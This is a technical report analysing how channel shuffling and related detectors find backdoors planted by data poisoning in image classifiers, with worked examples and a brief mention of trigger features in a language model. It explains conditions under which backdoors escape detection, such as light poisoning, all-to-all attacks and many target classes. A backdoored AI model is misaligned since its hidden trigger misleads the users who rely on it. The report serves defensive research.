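Zheng and colleagues then removed every channel whose sensitivity was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average. This removes at most a tenth of a layer's channels, because no more than a tenth of any set of numbers can lie that far above the mean. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, including a clean-label attack, an all-to-all attack and WaNet, the average attack success rate fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.03% to 93.36%.

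This is good evidence that these backdoors depended on a minority of channels that clean classification did not need. The trigger could still be spread across many channels in other layers, because cutting its path at one layer is enough to disable it. The clean-label attack left the least room for error in choosing the threshold, possibly because its channels stood out less.

Research on language models gives another reason to distinguish whether a channel responds to a trigger from whether the model's behaviour depends on that channel. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a model in which a trigger switches the output language. Single features often detected the trigger almost perfectly, but changing them did not always affect the model's behaviour. An auxiliary network extracts these features as directions in the activations, so they need not correspond to single channels.

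### From sparse channels to a different response

The argument of Cai and colleagues for shuffling has four steps:

1. In a late layer of a backdoored network, a triggered image depends on very few channels, perhaps only one.
2. The trigger works only if its channel meets a slice of the next layer's weights that responds to it in the right way.
3. Shuffling sends the trigger's channel to a different slice. No second channel can replace it, so the encoding probably fails. A clean image has many active channels that can serve as backups.
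4. Triggered and clean images therefore respond differently, and the class that contains the triggered ones stands out.

The third step needs qualification, because a random shuffle moves the backup channels too. On average, it leaves only one channel in place, however many the layer has. An even spread helps instead because, if every channel had exactly the same map, the next layer would compute the same weighted sum in any order. Real images don't produce identical maps, since the network uses differences between channels to distinguish an airplane from a frog.

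A single filter with one weight for each of four channels illustrates both effects. In this example, an airplane image produces the channel levels (3, 1, 3, 1), a frog image produces (1, 3, 1, 3), and a frog image stamped with the trigger produces (20, 3, 1, 3). The filter multiplies each level by its weight and adds the results, and a positive total counts as evidence for "airplane".

| Weights | Airplane | Frog | Stamped frog |
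|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 | −4 | 15 |
| Shuffle A: (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Shuffle B: (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −19 |

Both shuffles remove the difference between the airplane and the frog. The stamped frog's result depends almost entirely on which weight its first channel receives. Shuffle A leaves it looking like an airplane, while shuffle B reverses the evidence. Of the six ways to arrange these weights, three put 1 on the first channel and three put −1 there. A real layer has many filters and more varied weights, so a shuffle will rarely leave the trigger's path completely intact, but the effect on the trigger still depends on very few slices.

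The detector of Cai and colleagues compares the spread of movements within each class across classes. In the airplane class, this spread can become unusual whether triggered images move more or less than real airplanes. If a clean-label attacker has altered every airplane, the class must instead stand out as a whole.

### Retraining with a new shuffle at every step

Cai and colleagues also use shuffling to prepare a network for trigger recovery, which means working out what the trigger looks like. They continue training the backdoored network, with a new random channel order at each step. This takes five passes over 5,120 training images in batches of 128, or 200 weight updates, which is about 0.25% of the original training.

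The retrained networks lost much of their accuracy on clean images, but the trigger continued to work:

| Attack and dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before → after | Attack success before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 91.4% → 16.2% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 85.7% → 45.4% | 99.9% → 95.4% |
| BadNets, traffic signs | ResNet-20 | 98.5% → 25.9% | 100.0% → 98.4% |
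| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 83.3% → 14.4% | 90.1% → 99.2% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.1% → 10.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |

These results seem to conflict with Cai and colleagues' argument for detection. They expect a triggered image to fail under shuffling because it depends on so few channels, but they also use that sparsity to explain why the trigger survives in these results.

The difference could arise because retraining lets the weights adapt. The detector shuffles a network whose weights are otherwise fixed, so nothing corrects for a channel being paired with the wrong slice. Retraining adjusts the weights 200 times, and because the order changes at every step, it favours features that work in any order. It also continues to teach the backdoor if the 5,120 images are a random sample of the BadNets training set, since about 512 of them would then carry the trigger and the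 attacker's label.

In the four-channel example, the filter could learn the weights (1, 1, 1, 1). The totals would be 8 for the airplane, 8 for the frog and 27 for the stamped frog, whatever the order of the channels. This filter could detect an extremely active channel, but it could not distinguish an airplane from a frog. The retrained networks follow the same pattern. The clean-label attack's success rate also rose from 90.1% to 99.2%, which fits adaptation better than survival, although the original rate varied considerably between runs.

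This explanation is an inference from the training procedure. Repeating the retraining on clean images only could test it by removing the examples that reinforce the trigger.

A high attack success rate can also come from bias towards the target class. On CIFAR-10, a network that called every image an airplane would have 10% clean accuracy and 100% attack success without responding to the trigger. The WaNet result, with 10.2% clean accuracy, is close to this. The AlexNet result is stronger evidence that the network responds to the trigger. To reach 45.4% clean accuracy, AlexNet must correctly classify at least 35.4% of clean images as something other than airplane, so it can call at most 64.6% of clean images airplanes, compared with 95.4% of triggered images.

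### Survival without retraining

Adaptation cannot explain every case in which a trigger survives. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) shuffled the last few layers of a poisoned network without retraining it, then compared the class probabilities that the original and shuffled networks gave each image. The probabilities changed much less for triggered images than for clean ones, and this difference separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.984. They cite Cai and colleagues for the idea but reason in the opposite direction, suggesting that shuffling may leave a trigger's few connections intact while it ruins the many that a clean image needs.

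The two groups may disagree partly because they measure different things. Cai and colleagues measure how far a representation moves, and Hong and colleagues measure how much the predicted probabilities change. Under shuffle A in the example, the airplane's total moves from 4 to 0 and the stamped frog's from 15 to 19. Both totals move by 4, but only the airplane loses its evidence for the right class.

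Hong and colleagues warn that some random shuffles fail to expose the trigger, so they test each shuffled network on synthetic images before using it. They keep the network only if more than 2% of its scores lie over three standard deviations below the mean, far more than in a normal distribution. Otherwise, they try up to eight more shuffles.

They wanted to stop a backdoor from passing from a teacher network to a student network trained to imitate it, so they used the score to suppress suspicious images during this training. In a test without the selection step, shuffling cut a BadNets trigger's success rate in the student from 87.8% to 0.3%, but cut a watermark trigger's only from 93.9% to 57.0%.

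Adaptation therefore plausibly reconciles the retraining results with fragility under a fixed shuffle, but it doesn't show that triggers are generally fragile. There is better evidence that triggered and clean images often respond differently to shuffling, though which changes more can depend on the measurement and the shuffle.

### Recovering the trigger

Once the detector has named a target class, Cai and colleagues search for a small patch that sends images to it. The search adjusts a mask M, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern Δ, which supplies their new values:

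x′ = x(1 − M) + MΔ

Here x is the starting image and x′ the altered one. Neural Cleanse uses the original network for this search and normally starts from clean photographs. Cai and colleagues start from random noise and look for a patch that makes both the original and the retrained network predict the target class. Since the retrained network has lost most of its ordinary image features, the trigger should be easier to find there.

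The original network alone produced much weaker triggers with noise images than with clean photographs. Adding the retrained network made the results with noise about as good as those with clean images. This suggests that retraining preserved useful information about the trigger and did more than bias the network towards one class. But before measuring each recovered mask's success, Cai and colleagues set the mask to the true trigger's size of 5×5 pixels, which a defender would not know.

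### Less prominent backdoors

BadNets features are not easy to isolate on every measure. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fits a mask that divides a network's final features into two parts, one meant to classify clean images correctly and the other meant to classify them badly. It treats the second part as the potential backdoor features and measures its classification loss, which rises as predictions get worse. A high loss indicates prominent backdoor features.

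On CIFAR-10, the loss was only 0.26 for BadNets and 0.20 for Blend, which overlays a translucent pattern. It was between 2.25 and 2.80 for WaNet and two other attacks with less visible triggers. BTI-DBF, a detector that uses a similar division of features, identified all 20 networks backdoored by one of those attacks but only 5 of the 20 backdoored by BadNets. Xu and colleagues raised the BadNets figure to 18 by penalising the mask's size, so the original detector failed partly because of how it fitted the mask.

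The finding seems to contradict the single dominant channel that Cai and colleagues saw with BadNets, but the attacks differed. Xu and colleagues used a 3×3 patch and poisoned 5% of the training data, compared with a 5×5 patch and 10% in the experiments of Cai and colleagues. When Xu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, the loss for BadNets changed sharply:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Loss from potential backdoor features |
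|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.69% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 99.41% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 100.00% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 99.97% | 4.27 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, which Cai and colleagues used, BadNets was nearly as prominent as WaNet. At 1%, the attack still worked almost every time, but the supposed backdoor features had little effect on clean images. A dominant channel at 10% poisoning is therefore weak evidence that lighter poisoning will also produce one.

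The jump between 5% and 10% may overstate the change, because the loss also depends on how the mask divides the features. Giving all ten classes equal probability produces a loss of about 2.30, so a part with almost no features can have a high loss without containing a backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 example, raising the penalty on the mask from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the loss from 2.24 to 0.23. The loss of 4.27 at 50% poisoning is harder to explain this way, since it is well above 2.30.

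Prominence in this sense also differs from sparsity. Xu and colleagues fit the mask on clean images, where a channel that responds only to the trigger would be almost inactive. A backdoor could therefore have a low loss in their test and still depend on a single channel. Counting the channels that triggered images activate at a 1% poisoning rate would test Cai and colleagues' hypothesis more directly.

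## Measuring how each class's representations shift when channels are shuffled

If a trigger depends on only a few channels, shuffling the channels should disturb triggered and clean images by different amounts. Cai and colleagues measure this by running each training image through the trained network and through a copy with shuffled channels. They call the distance between the image's two representations the representation shift, and compare how much it varies within each class.

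### The procedure

A defender can carry out the measurement in six steps:

1. Split the training data by label into one set per class, D₁ to D_K, and take the same number of images from each.
2. Run every image x through the original network and store its representation f(x), the output of the last convolutional layer.
3. Copy the network. In each of the copy's last n convolutional layers, draw a random order π of the input channels and rearrange the weights so that W′[o, i] = W[o, π(i)] for every output channel o and input channel i. Leave everything else unchanged.
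4. Run the same images through the copy, store the new representations fₙ(x), and compute each image's representation shift, sₙ(x) = ‖f(x) − fₙ(x)‖₂. This is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the difference in each coordinate, add the squares and take the square root.
5. For each class k, compute the standard deviation of sₙ(x) over the images in D_k. Call it yₖ(n).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each value of n. The values of yₖ(n), plotted against n, form the sensitivity curve of class k.

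A class whose curve lies far from the others is the suspected target class, and a separate scoring rule measures that distance.

The shuffle leaves the output channels in order, so each number in fₙ(x) still comes from the same filter as its counterpart in f(x). If the defender also reordered the last layer's outputs, the distance would be large for almost every image, because it would compare one filter's response with another's. Images from all classes should also pass through the same shuffled copy, since differences between shuffles could otherwise look like differences between classes.

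Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel with a mean and variance recorded during training. The copy should keep these recorded values, because recalculating them from each batch would make an image's shift depend on the other images in the batch. The defender should also turn off random flips and crops so that both networks receive the same image.

Most of the networks that Cai and colleagues test have shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back later. Rearranging a layer's weights does not disturb its shortcut but rearranging the channels would, so the two operations are interchangeable only in a network without shortcuts.

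Cai and colleagues describe shuffling up to four layers, but they list the values of n as 0, 1, 2 and 3. If n is the number of shuffled layers, the method never shuffles more than three, and each curve has only three informative points, because at n = 0 the copy is identical to the original and every shift is zero. If n = 0 instead means one shuffled layer, each curve has four informative points. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between these readings.

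A defender can either draw new channel orders for every n or keep the orders already drawn and shuffle one more layer each time. Keeping the orders makes it easier to attribute a change in the curve to the added layer.

### A layer with three channels

To illustrate the calculation for n = 1, suppose the last convolutional layer has three input channels, each reduced to a single number, and two filters. The "airplane" filter has weights (1, 0, 4) and the "frog" filter has weights (0, 1, −4). The third channel responds to the trigger, so the trigger raises the airplane score and lowers the frog score.

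The shuffle swaps the first and third weights of both filters, giving (4, 0, 1) and (−4, 1, 0). The training set contains four clean frogs and four images labelled "airplane", two of which are stamped frogs.

| Image | Label | Input channels | Original output | Shuffled output | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | airplane | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, −4) | 5 |
| Airplane | airplane | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (8, −8) | 10 |
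| Stamped frog | airplane | (0, 2, 4) | (16, −14) | (4, 2) | 20 |
| Stamped frog | airplane | (1, 2, 6) | (25, −22) | (10, −2) | 25 |
| Frog | frog | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Frog | frog | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Frog | frog | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, −2) | 5 |
| Frog | frog | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3) | (4, −1) | 5 |

For the first stamped frog, the airplane score falls from 16 to 4 and the frog score rises from −14 to 2. The differences are 12 and 16, so the shift is √(12² + 16²) = 20.

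The four shifts in the airplane class have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 7.9. Those in the frog class have a mean and standard deviation of 2.5. The airplane class therefore has the higher point on the sensitivity plot. Both stamped frogs still score higher as airplanes than as frogs after the shuffle, so the detector can pick up a large shift even when the predicted label stays the same.

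The result depends on the shuffle. Three channels have only six possible orders, so it is easy to check them all:

| Airplane filter after the shuffle | Spread in the airplane class | Spread in the frog class |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 4), unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 4) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (4, 0, 1) | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| (1, 4, 0) | 10.6 | 4.5 |
| (0, 4, 1) | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| (4, 1, 0) | 10.1 | 3.3 |

In the first two orders, the trigger's channel stays matched with its own weights, and the two classes have equal spreads. In the other four, the poisoned class's spread is about 1.7 to 3.2 times the other class's. A random order leaves a given channel in place one time in three here, but only one time in 64 in a layer with 64 input channels, so shuffling a wider layer is much less likely to leave the trigger undisturbed.

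### Two groups of shifts under one label

Cai and colleagues attribute the target class's abnormal curve to the trigger's sparse encoding, but they do not derive the spread that this encoding should produce. This report adds that analysis, using the standard formula for the variance of a mixture. The conclusions from that analysis are inferences, not findings by Cai and colleagues.

Suppose a share p of the images in a class is poisoned. For a given shuffle, let m_c and V_c be the mean and variance of the clean images' shifts, and m_p and V_p those of the poisoned images' shifts. The variance of all the shifts in the class is

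y² = (1 − p)V_c + pV_p + p(1 − p)(m_p − m_c)²

The first two terms average the variation inside each group, and the last term comes from the gap between the groups' means. In the three-channel example, half of the airplane class is poisoned, each group has a variance of 6.25, and the means are 7.5 and 22.5. The class's variance is 6.25 + 0.25 × 15² = 62.5, and its square root is the 7.9 found above. Without the gap, the spread would have been 2.5, the same as in the frog class.

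Because the formula squares the gap, the last term increases the spread whichever group moves further, as long as the two kinds of image move by different distances on average. This helps because there is disagreement over whether a trigger is more or less fragile than ordinary features under shuffling.

The other terms can offset this increase. If the trigger dominates so much that every stamped image moves by the same distance, V_p is zero, and adding these images reduces the average variation inside the groups. When 53% of the class is poisoned, the two effects cancel if the gap is about 1.45 times the clean images' standard deviation, leaving the class with the same spread as if it were clean. With a smaller gap, its spread is unusually low, so a scoring rule should treat unusually low curves as suspicious too. Measuring several values of n also helps, since the effects are unlikely to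 cancel at all of them.

### Evidence for two groups

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues observed a mixture of this kind in individual channels of unshuffled networks. They ran 1,000 images, with and without the trigger, through a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and recorded the largest value in each channel's map before the nonlinear function. The two sets of values had almost the same distribution in typical channels, but in a typical backdoor channel (one whose removal weakens the backdoor) they formed two roughly bell-shaped groups with clearly different means.

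Zheng and colleagues locate these channels in two ways. A defender who has the poisoned training data can rescale each channel's values to the same variance and compute their differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A normal distribution has the highest possible entropy for its variance, so a mixture of two groups scores lower. A defender who has only the model and some clean images can compare the clean images' mean and variance in each channel with the values stored by batch normalisation. The stored values come from the mixed training data, so the gap should be largest in the backdoor channels.

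This evidence makes it more plausible that the target class contains two groups of responses, but it concerns activations before any shuffling. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the means differ noticeably only in backdoor channels, and their methods work only if this holds. The variance formula for shuffling also requires the two groups to move by different distances.

Measuring only the distance a representation shifts ignores the direction. If a shuffle moves a clean image's representation 5 units one way and a stamped image's 5 units the opposite way, the two distances are identical. Tran and colleagues found a related problem with unshuffled representations. The lengths of the representation vectors for 5,000 correctly labelled images and 500 poisoned ones overlapped substantially, but projecting the vectors onto the direction of greatest variation separated the two groups clearly.

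A defender could therefore keep the whole difference vector f(x) − fₙ(x) instead of only its length. The variance formula has a version for vectors, which Tran and colleagues derive for ordinary representations:

Σ = (1 − p)Σ_c + pΣ_p + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

Here Σ_c and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned groups, which describe how each group varies in every direction, and Δ is the difference between the groups' mean vectors. For the two images that move in opposite directions, Δ would be large even though the gap between their distances is zero. Applying spectral signatures to the difference vectors could detect this separation, but would require storing a vector for each image instead of a single number.

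The formula also applies to natural subgroups, such as the cats and dogs in Tran and colleagues' merged class of pets. If such a class were clean but a shuffle moved cats further than dogs, its spread would also increase. With equal numbers of each, the gap would have a weight of 0.25, the highest possible. An unusual curve can therefore come from an unusually varied class as well as a backdoor.

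### The effect of the poisoning rate

The gap is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the poisoned share of the target class. This share is usually much larger than the poisoning rate for the whole training set. For example, if an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 with images drawn evenly from all ten classes, the target airplane class ends up with 9,500 images, of which 5,000 are stamped, so p is about 53%.

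The table applies the same calculation to lower rates. For its last two columns, clean and poisoned shifts have the same standard deviation, σ.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images / class size | p | p(1 − p) | Increase in spread with a gap of 2σ | Gap needed to double the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 / 9,500 | 53% | 0.25 | 41% | 3.5σ |
| 1% | 500 / 5,450 | 9.2% | 0.083 | 15% | 6.0σ |
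| 0.1% | 50 / 5,045 | 1.0% | 0.0098 | 2% | 17.5σ |

At the 10% poisoning rate in Cai and colleagues' BadNets experiments, poisoned examples make up close to 50% of the target class, the share at which the gap adds the most variance. At a 0.1% rate, the same gap adds about one twenty-fifth as much. If the method depends mainly on this term, its results at 10% do not show that it would detect poisoning at much lower rates. A trigger that produces a very large gap could still stand out at those rates. However, the table holds the gap constant, and the gap could shrink as the rate falls because the network has fewer stamped examples from which to learn a strong response.

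Beyond a certain point, heavier poisoning lowers the weight. If the attacker stamped and relabelled half of the training set, the airplane class would contain 25,000 poisoned images and 2,500 clean ones. The weight would fall to 0.083, the same as at a 1% rate, because almost all the images in the class would belong to one group, the poisoned one.

Sorting by label makes the gap easier to see. Across the whole dataset, a 1% poisoning rate gives p(1 − p) = 0.0099. Within the target class, the value is 0.083, about eight times as high. Comparing images within one class also removes the variation due to differences between classes, such as airplanes, trucks and frogs.

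The advantage disappears if the attacker poisons every class equally. In an all-to-all attack with a 10% rate on CIFAR-10, each class loses 500 images to the next class and receives 500 from the previous one. Every class then has p = 10% and a weight of 0.09. If the gaps are similar, all the curves rise together and none looks abnormal. WaNet's noise mode, which Cai and colleagues use, can have a similar but milder effect, because its correctly labelled warped images can give even a clean class two groups with different shifts.

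### When every image in the class carries the trigger

In the clean-label experiment of Cai and colleagues, every image in the target class is poisoned, so only V_p remains in the formula. Detection still reached an AUROC of 0.997. The gap between clean and poisoned images cannot explain this result, so the stamped airplanes' shifts must vary among themselves by an unusual amount.

The channel levels and weights suggest one way this could happen. For a single layer without normalisation, let aᵢ be the level of channel i and wᵢ the list of weights that all the filters apply to it. The shuffle changes the layer's output by

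Σ aᵢ(wᵢ − w_π(i))

If every channel has the same level, the positive and negative terms cancel and shuffling does not change the output. If one channel dominates, such as the trigger channel, the sum is close to a single term, and the shift is roughly proportional to that channel's level, scaled by the distance between two weight vectors. For a clean image, many smaller terms contribute and partly cancel.

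The three-channel layer shows how this can affect a fully stamped class. When the shuffle swaps the first and third weights, an image's shift is five times the difference between its first and third channels. Four stamped airplanes with the channels (1, 0, 4), (2, 0, 4), (1, 0, 6) and (2, 0, 6) have shifts of 15, 10, 25 and 20. The standard deviation of these shifts is 5.6, compared with 2.5 for the frogs.

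But if the trigger channel's level is always 4, the spread no longer reveals the attack, because the trigger moves the whole class without increasing its spread. With two copies each of the first two images, the shifts are 15, 10, 15 and 10. Their standard deviation is 2.5, the same as for the frogs. The mean shift still reveals the attack, since it is 12.5 for these airplanes and 2.5 for the frogs.

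Cai and colleagues report that detection also works when they replace the standard deviation with the mean, so the method does not depend entirely on differences within the class. This fits the idea that a fully stamped class moves by an unusual distance as a whole, but it doesn't show which feature of the images causes the movement.

The network in this experiment may also rely on the patch far more than a network in an ordinary BadNets attack does, because every airplane in its training data carries the patch. One-tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are airplanes, so the BadNets network's clean accuracy would fall from 91.4% to about 82% if it stopped recognising airplanes without the patch. The clean-label network's clean accuracy of 83.3% is close to this, although other effects of the altered images could also explain the drop.

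The abnormal curve might also come from the changes to the airplanes' ordinary content, which affect the entire class. Shuffling might therefore expose the unusual content instead of the trigger. A control experiment could train networks on airplanes with the same changes but no patch. If their airplane curves were equally abnormal, the clean-label result would provide little evidence about sparse trigger channels.

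For a partly poisoned class, the mean shift is m_c + p(m_p − m_c). On CIFAR-10, the poison moves it by about half the gap between m_c and m_p at a 10% poisoning rate, but by only a hundredth of the gap at a 0.1% rate. When poison is rare and the gap is larger than about 1.4σ, the standard deviation is more sensitive than the mean, allowing for sampling error in both, because a few distant images contribute to the variance through their squared distance. The mean is more useful when nearly every image is poisoned or when the terms in the variance formula cancel. A defender can get both from the same shifts with almost no extra computation.

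### How many images to use

If the defender uses only a sample of each class, the standard deviation is an estimate. In a mirror of the code repository that Cai and colleagues released, the detection commands set the number of images to 1,024, but it is unclear from the commands whether this is per class or in total.

Cai and colleagues estimate that, with the same network, detection takes four times as much computation on a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes as on CIFAR-10, which has ten. This suggests a fixed number per class, because a fixed total would have required about the same computation on both. It doesn't establish that the number per class was 1,024.

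Whether the 1,024 images are divided among the classes or drawn from each class matters when poisoning is light. If a class's shifts are normally distributed, the standard error of their standard deviation is about 1/√(2(N − 1)) of the true value, where N is the number of images from that class. Dividing 1,024 images among ten classes gives an N of about 102 and an error of 7%, compared with 2.2% for 1,024 images per class.

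At a 1% poisoning rate, a gap of 2σ raises the spread by 15%, which is about twice the sampling error with 102 images and seven times the error with 1,024. The detector compares ten classes, and the largest of ten chance fluctuations is typically about one and a half standard errors above zero, so the poisoned class is much easier to distinguish with the larger sample.

At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the expected increase of 2% is smaller than the sampling error even with 1,024 images per class. A random sample of 102 images from the airplane class would contain one poisoned image on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. A sample of 1,024 would contain about ten. The estimates would be even less reliable if the shifts were heavy-tailed, with the representations of a few images moving exceptionally far.

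Using every image in the training set removes this sampling error, but clean classes can still differ. If the frog class naturally has a spread 10% larger than the truck class, using more images will make the estimate of this difference more precise but won't reduce the difference itself. The poison's effect has to exceed these natural differences as well.

### How many shuffles to draw

Using more images cannot correct for an unlucky shuffle, because every image passes through the same shuffle. In the three-channel example, the order that leaves the trigger's weights in place gives both classes a spread of 0.7, no matter how many copies of the images are added. Hong and colleagues found that unlucky shuffles also occur in real networks.

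Cai and colleagues independently trained 25 backdoored and 25 clean networks for each combination of attack, dataset and architecture. They do not report error bars for repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how often shuffling the same network's channels again would change whether it is classified as backdoored. This matters more to a defender than the average over 50 networks, because a defender usually has one suspect network.

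The simplest remedy is to repeat the measurement with several shuffles and average each class's standard deviation at every n. In the three-channel example, the average over all six orders is 6.0 for the airplane class and 2.5 for the frog class. The two uninformative orders reduce the difference between the classes, but it is still clear. The defender can also record how often the same class has the most unusual curve. If the most unusual class changes from shuffle to shuffle, a high score from any single shuffle is weak evidence.

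The result depends on whether the defender averages over the shuffles before or after taking the standard deviation. Averaging each image's shift first partly cancels variation specific to one shuffle, which favours images that move unusually far under most shuffles. Taking the standard deviation for each shuffle first preserves cases in which the trigger moves far under some shuffles and hardly at all under others. It is also closer to the original procedure.

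Repeating the measurement takes much less computation than training the network. With 20 shuffles at each of three depths, every image needs 60 forward passes through shuffled copies of the network and one through the original. For 1,024 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, this comes to about 625,000 forward passes, equivalent to 12.5 passes over the training set. Training one of Cai and colleagues' networks takes 200 passes over the training set, and each pass also involves calculating weight updates.

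## Turning class scores into a verdict

Channel shuffling gives the defender one sensitivity curve per class. Cai and colleagues score how far each curve lies from the typical one, then check whether any score is too high to be ordinary variation between classes.

### Distance, tendency and the anomaly index

The typical curve is the median of all the classes' curves, taken separately at each number of shuffled layers, n. The distance term adds up the gaps between class k's curve and this median:

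Φd = Σₙ |yₖ(n) − medianⱼ yⱼ(n)|

The tendency term compares the shapes of the curves and ignores their heights. It subtracts each curve's own mean to get ŷₖ, then takes the standard deviation, over n, of the gap between ŷₖ and the median of these centred curves:

Φt = stdₙ[ŷₖ(n) − medianⱼ ŷⱼ(n)]

The class's score is Φdev = Φd + 0.01Φt.

Suppose the median curve is (0, 2, 4, 6) and the airplane curve is (0, 5, 8, 11). The gaps are 0, 3, 4 and 5, so Φd is 12. The centred curves are (−3, −1, 1, 3) and (−6, −1, 2, 5). If (−3, −1, 1, 3) is also the median centred curve, the gaps are −3, 0, 1 and 2, and Φt is 1.87. The score is 12.02, almost all of it from the distance term. For four-point curves like these, the tendency term always adds less than half a percent to the distance, so at this weight it matters only when two classes nearly tie.

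Because Φd uses absolute gaps, a curve far below the others scores as high as one far above them. This is useful, since poison can also make a class's spread unusually low.

The anomaly index then measures how unusual each score is:

Aₖ = (Φdev of class k − median Φdev) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the classes' scores from their median. A single extreme class would distort a mean and a standard deviation, but it barely moves a median. Some implementations multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. Cai and colleagues specify neither this factor nor a general cut-off for the index.

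### From one poisoned class to ten

The following example uses invented spreads for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. To keep it short, each curve has one point, so the tendency term is zero. Poison adds 20 to the spread of each target class. In the first case only airplane is a target class, and in the second the first five classes are.

| Class | Spread, one target | Distance | Index | Spread, five targets | Distance | Index |
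|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 30 | 18.5 | 16 | 30 | 9 | −1 |
| Car | 9 | 2.5 | 0 | 29 | 8 | −1.5 |
| Bird | 14 | 2.5 | 0 | 34 | 13 | 1 |
| Cat | 15 | 3.5 | 1 | 35 | 14 | 1.5 |
| Deer | 12 | 0.5 | −2 | 32 | 11 | 0 |
| Dog | 13 | 1.5 | −1 | 13 | 8 | −1.5 |
| Frog | 11 | 0.5 | −2 | 11 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Horse | 10 | 1.5 | −1 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Ship | 8 | 3.5 | 1 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Truck | 7 | 4.5 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 1.5 |

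With one target, the median spread is 11.5, the median distance is 2.5 and the MAD is 1. The airplane class has a distance of 18.5, so its index is (18.5 − 2.5) / 1 = 16. No clean class has an index above 2.

With five targets, the median spread is 21, halfway between the highest clean class and the lowest poisoned one. Every class is now far from the median, so being far from it is no longer unusual. A poisoned class (cat) and a clean one (truck) share the highest index, 1.5.

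The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of targets, with the classes poisoned in the order listed. The last column gives the AUROC that Cai and colleagues measured for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20.

| Target classes | Highest index in the example | Class with that index | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | cat (clean) | – |
| 1 | 16 | airplane (poisoned) | 1.000 |
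| 2 | 7.5 | airplane (poisoned) | 0.978 |
| 3 | 7.2 | bird (poisoned) | 0.981 |
| 4 | 3.9 | cat (poisoned) | 0.902 |
| 5 | 1.5 | cat (poisoned) and truck (clean) | 0.770 |
| 6 | 3.9 | truck (clean) | – |
| 10 | 1.7 | cat (poisoned) | – |

The index weakens with each added target, because each one raises the MAD. At five targets, the backdoored network has a slightly lower index than the clean one. At six, the poisoned classes are the majority and set the median, so the rule flags the network but identifies a clean class as the target. Cai and colleagues also conclude that their method works only when the target classes are a minority.

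Their AUROC at five targets is still well above 0.5. A likely reason is that real backdoors don't raise all five curves by the same amount, so one class can still look unusual.

Flagging the network is also easier than finding every target class. When the example has four target classes, their indices are 3.9, 3.7, 2.8 and 2.6. A cut-off of 3 would flag the network but miss two of them, and AUROC over networks would not reflect those misses.

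Cai and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.945 for a source-specific backdoor, which works only on images from certain classes. With only one target class, the median is still reliable, so the score is probably lower because the trigger is less dominant and the target's curve is less distinctive.

### Clean classes that stand out

The index also assumes that clean classes have similar scores. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, argue that this assumption is often false. Their evidence comes from detectors that inspect a trained model without its training data, but those detectors also give each class a score and look for an outlier.

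One of them, MM-BD, searches for the input with the largest margin for each class, meaning the gap between that class's score and the highest score of any other class. *MM-BD* (2022) argues that a trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, while ordinary subjects such as birds vary, so the network overfits to the trigger and gives the target class an unusually large margin.

A clean class with strong, distinctive features can also reach a large margin. Such a class causes a false alarm in a clean network, and in a backdoored one it can hide the target class by matching or exceeding the target's score. *MM-BD* acknowledges that a class whose images all share the same features can form an "intrinsic" backdoor that is hard to tell from a planted one, and that severely unequal class sizes may have a similar effect. Channel shuffling carries a comparable risk, because a clean class with natural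 subgroups may have a large spread.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which suppresses each class's own features before comparing the classes. This should leave little in a clean class but leave the trigger in the target class.

The idea is derived for a linear classifier, which scores class k by taking the dot product of an input's feature vector and a weight vector, wₖ. A clean class's weight vector is a combination of its training images' feature vectors. The target class's weight vector also includes a contribution from triggered images of another class. If the input's feature vector must have length 1, the highest score a class can reach equals the length of wₖ.

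Suppose there are three features: one typical of airplanes, one typical of trucks and one produced by the trigger. The target class, airplane, has weights (3, 0, 4), and the clean class, truck, has weights (0, 6, 0). The highest scores are 5 for airplane and 6 for truck, so truck looks more suspicious. CSO allows only inputs at right angles to the class's own clean images, which removes the airplane feature from the airplane search and the truck feature from the truck search. The highest scores become 4 for airplane and 0 for truck, so airplane now looks more suspicious.

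In a deep network, CSO replaces this strict condition with a penalty. For each class, it fits a mask that picks out the features the network needs to recognise ten clean images of that class. During the search, it penalises inputs whose features point in the same direction as the masked features of those images. This weakens a clean class's natural advantage but doesn't remove it.

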